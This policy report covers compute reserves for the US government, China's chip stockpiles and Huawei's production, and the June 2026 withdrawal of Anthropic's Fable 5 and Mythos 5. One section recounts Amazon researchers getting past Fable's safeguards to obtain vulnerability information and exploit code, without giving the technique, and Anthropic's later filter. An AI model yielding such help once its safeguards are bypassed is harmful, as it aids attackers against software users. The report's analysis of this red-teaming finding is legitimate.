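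The comparison with oil is also weaker than it looks. Foreign producers could cut off America's oil, but most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States, where no foreign government can switch it off. The shortage that Lehane described arose because agencies had bought too little of the right equipment, so his request looks more like a larger fleet than a reserve. He may still be right that the government needs the extra equipment. A true reserve would make more sense as protection against a war over Taiwan, which could stop deliveries of new chips for years.

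### A reserve of commercial data centres

The Pentagon plans to build its own AI computing capacity. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in May, describes an "AI Arsenal" with three sizes of facility. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train large models on classified data. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt them for particular commands, and units of up to one megawatt would travel with forces in the field. The department usually takes three to five years to build new infrastructure, so it would use commercial capacity in the meantime.

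In August the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, proposed making commercial capacity a permanent part of military planning. The Pentagon would establish a Strategic Compute Reserve, again modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, and negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance. Operators would secure and certify the sites in peacetime so that the sites could switch to classified work in a war. The think tank noted that the Pentagon had requested nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in the 2027 financial year, but argued that a war with China would need far more compute than planned.

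Security is the hard part of this proposal. An airliner can carry soldiers with few changes, whereas a commercial data centre may employ foreign staff, serve thousands of customers from the same machines and have weaker physical protection than a military base. If the operator fixes these problems in advance, it pays for guards and vetted staff every day and will expect the government to reimburse it.

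Maj. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, suggested a cheaper approach in QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (2026). In an emergency, the military would run classified jobs in ordinary commercial data centres and rely on software to control access and erase the data afterwards. Google Cloud already protects some sensitive but unclassified government information this way. Carroll accepts that software controls can fail, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if it lets the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks.

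The think tank's version seems safer. If a flaw in the software exposes war plans, the damage could easily exceed the benefit of a faster model, and officials in a crisis would have no time to look for flaws. Carroll's approach may suit less secret work, such as logistics, and using it there would free classified machines for everything else.

Commercial data centres are also targets. According to Stanley, Iranian drones and missiles struck some in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the Iran war. A reserve in American commercial data centres would be much harder to reach with drones, but if it relied on a few very large sites, it could lose much of its capacity to a single attack or power failure.

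### Memorandum 11 and diverse suppliers

The government also worries that a supplier will refuse to serve it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Anthropic's technology to "any lawful use". Anthropic resisted, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain threat. The White House still let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, because the agency lacked the newest chips and Mythos could run on older ones. The chip shortage had made the agency dependent on a supplier that another part of the government was trying to avoid.

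On 5 June President Trump ordered agencies to reduce this kind of dependence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. It also directed them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which American forces depend. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

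With several approved models, an agency can keep working if one developer withdraws. But the memorandum does less about the chips and cloud services those models depend on. Models from three developers offer little protection if all three need the same Nvidia chip and run on the same company's classified cloud. The ban on outside interference covers only companies and adversaries, not the US government. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

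Trump asked for a roadmap, due within 90 days, for giving all national security agencies adequate access to compute, including new high-security facilities. Everything in the memorandum depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum also establishes a "Strategic Reserve", which is a pool of outside AI experts the government can call on and contains no chips.

### What Congress has done

Congress has done little so far to create a compute reserve. Its defence policy law for 2026 amended an existing plan for military high-performance computing to require the Pentagon to consider energy and usage requirements when it puts data centres on bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The change is sensible, but it does not provide any computing capacity.

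The armed services committees of both houses approved their 2027 defence bills in June 2026, but MeriTalk reported that both houses still had to pass their versions and agree on a common text. The House committee's bill included a "Civil Reserve Industrial Base". The name recalls the air fleet, but it is unclear whether data centres would count. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a separate bill for the intelligence agencies, reached the Senate calendar in May. These bills authorise spending, but the money comes from appropriations. The government keeps the details of intelligence budgets secret, so Congress could fund the $9 billion request without the public learning of it.

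The administration has also been making deals with companies. In October eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a research consortium linked to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, put Nvidia's share at $1 billion and OpenAI's at $200 million. As in the 2020 consortium, companies are contributing access that scientists can use straight away. But credits run out, and their usefulness in a shortage depends on how willing companies are to honour them when paying customers are waiting.

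The Pentagon may also lend $5 billion to Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing power, according to ServerNews' *Пентагон ведёт переговоры о предоставлении $5 млрд неооблачному стартапу Fluidstack* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In November, the Army offered land at nine bases to developers who would build data centres along with their own power plants (Wilkins, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, 2026). Developers would have to keep the base powered for 14 days if the public grid failed (Udinmwen, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, 2026). The Army is trading land for a reserve of electricity. It could use the same lease to ask for a claim on the computers, and the Pentagon could do so through its loan.

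### What it would cost to keep 100,000 accelerators idle

None of these proposals has a public cost estimate for a large reserve, but the formula for holding cost gives a rough one. Suppose the government buys 100,000 H100-class accelerators. The price-performance figure in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* implies about $45,000 per chip, or $4.5 billion in total, and a plausible range is $3 billion to $5 billion. With servers, networking and cooling, the chips would need 130 to 180 megawatts, and this estimate assumes 150.

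Interest at 4.5%, the rate used for oil above, comes to about $200 million a year. The chips' loss of value is much larger. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a chip whose price follows the market loses about 24% of its value each year, or $1.09 billion for the whole stock in the first year.

The chips also need a building. If a finished one with cooling and a grid connection costs $10 million per megawatt and lasts 20 years, interest and depreciation come to about $140 million a year. Staff, security, repairs and a little standby power might cost another $100 million a year. Both annual totals are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the result.

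The total is about $1.5 billion a year, or $15,300 per chip. If the chips cost $3 billion, the total would be $1.1 billion, and if they cost $5 billion, it would be $1.7 billion. Holding idle chips costs a government about a third of their value each year, compared with about 5% for oil.

The government would save little by leaving the chips in boxes. Interest and depreciation alone would come to $1.3 billion, and in a crisis there would be nowhere to run the chips. It could keep only the building ready, for about a tenth of the full cost, and buy chips when it needed them. That would help if domestic demand rose suddenly, but not if chip deliveries stopped.

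If the shortage of 2026 continued and chips lost only 10% of their resale value a year, the cost of the idle reserve would fall to about $900 million. That saving may not last, since a reserve bought at the peak of a shortage could lose value faster than usual when supply catches up.

### The same chips in daily use

A government can instead rent the chips out and keep a right of first call, which lets it take them back at short notice in an emergency. If customers use the chips 80% of the time, they rent about 700 million chip-hours a year. If the normal rent is $2.50 an hour and customers want 20% off because they may lose service, the government receives $2.00 an hour, or $1.4 billion a year.

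| Yearly cost, 100,000 accelerators | Idle | In daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $200 million | $200 million |
| Loss of value | $1,090 million | $1,090 million |
| Building and grid connection | $140 million | $140 million |
| Staff, repairs and electricity | $100 million | $250 million |
| Rent received | none | –$1,400 million |
| Net cost | $1,530 million | $280 million |

Renting out the machines for daily use cuts the cost by more than four-fifths. The government would also know that the machines worked, because customers would report failures. Taking them all back for a month would cost about another $117 million in lost rent.

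The result depends heavily on the rent, which can change quickly. If a slump in AI demand pushed the rent down to $1.20 an hour after the discount, the net cost would rise to about $840 million, still little more than half the cost of the idle reserve. In a shortage, rents and resale values would both be higher and the government might make a profit, but it would find it harder to take the chips away from customers who could not get others.

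### Idle, shared or contracted

Instead of owning the chips, the government could pay a cloud company each year for the right to take over 100,000 of its accelerators at an agreed price. The company would need customers willing to lose service in return for a discount, which the fee would have to cover. A discount of 10 to 20% on an hourly rent of $2.50 comes to between $175 million and $350 million a year, before the cost of securing the site for classified work. That is close to the net cost of the shared reserve, but the company puts up the capital and bears the loss if chip prices fall.

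| | Idle | Shared | Contracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Government | Government | Cloud company |
| Yearly cost for 100,000 | About $1.5 billion | About $0.3 billion | $0.2–0.35 billion, plus security |
| Likely time to switch over | Hours | Days | Days to weeks |
| Who loses service in a crisis | Nobody | Customers who rent the government's chips | The company's customers |
| Main risk | Chips go out of date unused | Rents fall | The company does not deliver |

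Supporters of the air fleet model give the last risk too little attention. If rents tripled to $7.50 an hour in a crisis while the government's agreed price stayed at $2.50, a company that held back 100,000 chips for a month could earn about $365 million more by renting them to other customers. The penalty for failing to deliver must be larger than that, or companies may withhold their chips when the government calls on the reserve.

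In a country short of chips, a contracted reserve also takes them from other users, as the pandemic consortium did, rather than adding to the supply. This is acceptable if the contract says who loses service first. Most jobs that can wait, such as training experiments or archive processing, can be delayed with little harm.

Idle capacity still makes sense for a small amount of very urgent work, such as classified jobs that cannot wait days for a commercial site to switch over. Keeping idle the 6,000 accelerators that would have covered Maven's peak, on generous assumptions, would cost about $90 million a year, or 1% of the intelligence agencies' request. Beyond that, the government gets far more protection for its money from shared chips or a contract. If it chooses a contract, it should hold the yearly exercises that the 2021 blueprint called for, because only a drill would show how long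 a company takes to move its customers off, wipe the machines and load a classified model.

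## China: chip stockpiles and the drive for domestic chips

Chinese companies want chips whose supply a foreign government can cut off. The United States has tightened its export rules several times since October 2022, often after months of public hints, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. As far as is publicly known, the stockpiles belong mainly to companies, which use most of the chips immediately. This avoids the cost of idle chips that makes an American reserve expensive, but it leaves little in storage for an emergency.

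### What companies bought before each ban

The October 2022 rules set performance limits, and Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just under them. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chip to slow the links between chips but left the processing power unchanged. Nvidia could legally sell China the resulting A800 and the H800, a similar version of the H100, until October 2023. Former officials told Allen that the US government had understood the problem by December 2022.

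Chinese firms stockpiled chips during that year. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery in 2023 and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The start-up 01.AI bought enough Nvidia chips to last 18 months, according to Capital Brief's *China AI startup stockpiled Nvidia chips before ban*. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that DeepSeek, which developed the V3 and R1 models, also built up a stock and adapted its models to run well on older hardware. The final training run for V3 used 2,048 H800s for about two months, so a modest stock was enough for a model close to the frontier at the time.

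ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also tried to stockpile the H20, Nvidia's later chip for China. They asked for about a million, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. The United States stopped the shipments in April, before Nvidia had delivered them all.

By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the processing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is as much as a hundred clusters of the size that trained V3. The price works out to about $82,000 per H100 equivalent, nearly twice the price assumed above for an American reserve. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because it has more memory than the H100 and so does better at inference than its processing power suggests.

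The largest stockpile was of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in all, seven million of them in that month. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had struggled to sell this memory to the makers of Western AI chips, so it welcomed the orders.

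Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, has 128 gigabytes of memory, which uses eight of the stockpiled stacks. Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of these chips. Huawei made roughly 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025, so the memory covered about two years of production at that rate.

Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on manufacturing equipment. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from its rules and asks their governments to impose matching controls. Patel and colleagues found that these controls often came six months late or never, and Chinese factories ordered years' worth of machines in the meantime. Several Japanese suppliers came to depend on China for more than 40% of their revenue. CXMT, China's main memory maker, expected Washington to blacklist it in 2024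 and bought years' worth of tools in advance, but Washington never did. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year. It used some of the machines in its own factories and took others apart to learn how to copy them.

Some of the foreign chips and components in Chinese hands arrived in breach of American rules, which makes all these totals uncertain.

### The memory runs out before the replacement is ready

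A stockpile can bridge a gap only if it lasts until domestic production takes over. Huawei has been drawing on its memory since late 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the last of it in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
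| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM |

The stockpile remaining at the start of the year was enough to make about 280,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. By Epoch AI's figures, these account for about a quarter of the processing power Huawei will produce in 2026.

Chinese memory makers cannot yet make up the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. CXMT is preparing to produce HBM3E, a more advanced type, but only a little over 20% of the chips from its production line are usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). The shortage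 has already raised prices. Huawei's quote for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. That is only slightly more than the 880,000 it will produce this year with help from the stockpile, so its output is likely to be low in 2027.

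Huawei has still done better than some analysts expected. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. A model first reads the prompt, which mostly takes processing power, and then writes the answer, which mostly takes fast memory. Huawei got past the predicted limit by designing the 950PR for reading prompts, so that it can use slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity, and keeping the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Half of this year's chips are therefore suited to only part of the work, but Huawei could not have made them otherwise.

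### How a chip stockpile ages

Most of the memory stockpile is also outdated for Huawei's newer designs. It is HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, which Huawei can use only in an older chip. The 950DT needs faster memory in 24-gigabyte stacks.

Advances in foreign chips have further reduced the stockpile's value. If Huawei had used all 13 million stacks in 910Cs, the chips would have had the processing power of about 1.3 million H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A stock that lasted Huawei two years therefore equals about three weeks of Nvidia's current output. China's grain authority avoids this decline by rotating its stock, but a chip buyer cannot replace old chips with newer ones that are banned.

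However, a stockpile may gain value even as it shrinks relative to Nvidia's output. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The price of the H200, a 2023 design, rose because Chinese companies needed more computing power and could not easily buy anything better. A company that had bought H200s early would have made a large profit on paper while falling further behind its American competitors.

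Chipmaking machines probably keep their value best, because a factory can use them for many years and each one adds to domestic output. But they need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, and foreign governments can block those too.

### State money and rules that favor Chinese chips

The Chinese government began paying for a domestic chip industry well before the American export controls. It set up the first of its national chip investment funds, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014. The third, launched in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and has put some $2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues.

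The government has also created demand for Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment. In late 2025 it told data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials decided case by case on projects that were further along. Sources told Reuters at the end of 2025 that companies seeking approval for new chipmaking capacity had to show that at least half their equipment would be Chinese. The government has not published this rule, and officials relax it for advanced production lines where no adequate Chinese machine exists.

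Beijing has been almost as strict about private purchases. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted the imports. Later that year President Trump let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and China kept most of those out too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000, according to AsiaOne.

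About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so together these chips have about two-thirds of the processing power of all the chips Huawei will produce this year. If customers used them 80% of the time at $2.50 an hour, the rent assumed earlier for an H100, they would provide about $10 billion worth of computing a year. China is giving up that computing to keep demand for its own chips high, though Chinese companies can recover some of the loss by renting chips abroad.

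Officials reportedly told companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. This split is sensible because training a large model needs thousands of chips working closely together, which is where Chinese products are weakest. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

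Chinese companies are still trying to buy whatever American hardware they can. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year.

### How good Chinese chips are in late 2026

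Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the processing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and similar memory speed. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the 950DT's processing power. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times next year, when Nvidia moves to its next designs. Huawei plans to sell the Ascend 960 from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend with peak performance close to that of Nvidia's late-2024 B200.

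Chinese chips are also worse value than they first appear. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and concluded that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar. At the $37,000 Huawei quoted in September, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

The main cause is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Even the 910C was only partly Chinese, as a teardown found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

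Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system joins up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. The numbers are not directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared links. How well the shared links work depends on the software, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this.

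### Did the controls delay China or speed it up?

People who think the controls backfired usually point first to Nvidia's falling market share in China. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 39% in 2024 and projects 8% for 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

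*Why China Succeeds* (2026) argues that American sanctions may have sped up self-sufficiency in some respects, by keeping foreign competitors out and giving Chinese products time to mature. This is plausible, particularly for software. Before 2022, few Chinese developers had reason to struggle with Huawei's programming tools when Nvidia's were much better. Now many have to, and their bug reports help Huawei improve its tools.

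Market share is a misleading measure of self-sufficiency, though. A country that makes one chip and imports nine equally powerful ones has a domestic share of 10%. If it loses the imports, its share rises to 100%, but it has only a tenth of the computing power it had before. The H200's price and the orders for RTX cards suggest that Chinese companies would still buy far more from Nvidia if the US and Chinese governments let them. Nvidia also still dominates frontier training, the most demanding part of the market, even though Chinese chips have more than half of the market overall (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

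Those who think the controls worked point to how little compute China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the computing power Huawei produced in 2025 at 5% of Nvidia's and projects a fall to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI concludes that the controls made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026, over three times as many chips as it is now likely to make. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to loosen the controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines, which is good evidence that memory was the binding limit.

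Much of the disagreement goes away when controls on finished chips are considered separately from controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Huawei customers it would otherwise struggle to win, while restrictions on memory and equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make. So far the second effect has been much larger. If the United States had blocked only finished chips, Huawei would probably be much further along.

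It is harder to say whether China would have tried as hard to make its own chips without any export controls. Patel and colleagues argue that Beijing wanted domestic chips long before 2022 and that selling it more American ones would only meet its needs until local factories were ready. Beijing's decision to turn away H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell supports their argument. But by then China had faced three years of bans, and its officials had good reason to expect another. If China had never lost its supply, its government might have been content to let companies keep buying from Nvidia.

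The long-run effect is also uncertain. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that export controls have historically had little lasting success in stopping technology from spreading. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's memory production grows about 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That output would be very large by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

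The clearest evidence should come in 2027, when Huawei will have to make chips largely without its stockpile. If its output holds up with Chinese memory, the two years the stockpile lasted will have been nearly enough time to develop a domestic supply. If output drops, Beijing will have to choose between letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong and leaving its AI companies short of compute.

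## June 2026: the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Chinese companies could stockpile chips because the US government usually hinted at new export rules months in advance, but Anthropic's customers had no such warning. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Within hours nobody could use them, including Americans, and general access did not return until 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

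### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, meant for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to find and fix flaws in important software.

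On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable into giving information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

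The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Its technical staff went to Washington that weekend to meet officials.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable stayed off until Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited a little longer.

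### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect at once, without public notice or consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg.

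Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in listed countries. The regulation lists only a few countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement worldwide, including to allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

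It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

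Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on millions of the model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this would probably not persuade a court. Engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

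In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's authority was at least plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so a model's dangerous answers might count as exports even if ordinary access does not. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

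Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so Legion no longer needed an urgent ruling, and the government can probably use the same legal theory again.

### Why Americans and cloud customers lost access too

Lutnick's order applied only to "foreign persons", meaning people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. It covered foreigners inside the country, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking connections from abroad. Anthropic would have had to establish every user's status within 90 minutes, and it had no reliable way of checking nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people also use a model without logging in, because their employer's software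 calls it automatically.

A later order could be more selective. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could block only foreigners. American companies also lost the models in June, so they had a strong reason to press for a quick settlement. If only foreign customers were cut off, they would have fewer allies in Washington and might wait much longer to regain access.

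Many businesses buy Claude from a cloud company and choose the country where their requests run, but neither choice protected them from the withdrawal. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) includes a copy of Amazon's notice to customers, which said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Microsoft's cloud and its GitHub Copilot coding assistant also lost Fable. The licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so the order would still have applied to a German company running the model on a server in Frankfurt.

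Customers could not claim compensation either. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend service when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits providing it, and exclude liability for any resulting loss. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) explains that other suppliers' terms also often protect the supplier, by treating a government order as force majeure, an event outside the parties' control. This frees the supplier from its obligations and usually leaves the customer owing the fees.

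Lawyers at Bristows suggest that large customers negotiate for proper notice, lower fees if a model is withdrawn, and the right to leave without penalty. These terms would reduce the financial loss, but no supplier can promise to break its own government's law. Only the US government could promise not to cut customers off, so proposals for guaranteed access are addressed to governments.

### What users lost

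Most users lost little because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Work in progress failed, and new requests fell back to another model. Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers could keep the same account and software and return to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before.

Computer security teams fared worse. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so its partners had no equal substitute. American partners waited two weeks for access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for international partners. As written, the order even covered the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

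Fable was also slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, or classifier, to block the technique that Amazon reported, and the filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that the model performed worse than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### Compared with an oil embargo

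| | Arab oil embargo, 1973–74 | Fable and Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to buyers | Months of public threats | None |
| Time until deliveries stopped | Weeks, while tankers at sea kept arriving | About 90 minutes |
| Buyers' own stocks | Company stocks, no joint reserve | None possible |
| Substitutes | Other producers' oil, at up to four times the old price | Slightly older models, at once |
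| Duration | About five months | 18 days |

The cut-off was far faster than the embargo and did far less damage, but it was harder to get around. In 1973 the oil companies rerouted cargoes, so the countries under embargo had roughly the same shortages as everyone else. Nobody could reroute Fable, because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every copy and all had to obey the same order.

A reserve modelled on the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would have been of little use, because that reserve needs up to 13 days to start releasing oil, and by then the cut-off was two-thirds over. A reserve of chips would not have helped even if it had been ready that evening, because no chips had been lost. A French data centre with 100,000 idle accelerators could not have run Fable, because France did not have the model's weights. A government could have kept the weights of a weaker open model ready,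 but Opus 4.8 already served as the fallback in June.

The outcome would have been very different if Lutnick had named every Anthropic model, or if he had acted a year later, after banks and hospitals had built their systems around Fable. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that AI users need agreements like those IEA members made for oil, to protect them against a cut-off, and points out that none exist.

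### The case for switching Fable off

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way round Fable's safeguards, that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Someone familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the calls before the letter suggest that Anthropic at least knew officials were worried.

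The danger was real in principle, because Fable is Mythos with filters, and anyone who got past all of them would have one of the best hacking tools in existence. An attacker needs only a few hours to find a serious flaw, and withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo the discovery. Officials heard on Thursday, from a company that knows the model well, that the filters could fail, so they had a reasonable argument for stopping first and investigating later. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

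Anthropic's later tests considerably weaken the case for the withdrawal. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers lost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's actions are consistent with it. Lutnick lifted the order once Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity.

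The order was also badly suited to the danger, because export law applies only to foreigners. It barred a lawyer in Toronto but would have left an American criminal free to use the model. No statute allowed Lutnick to withdraw a dangerous model from everybody. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should have such a power, based on outside assessments and with safeguards against political favouritism.

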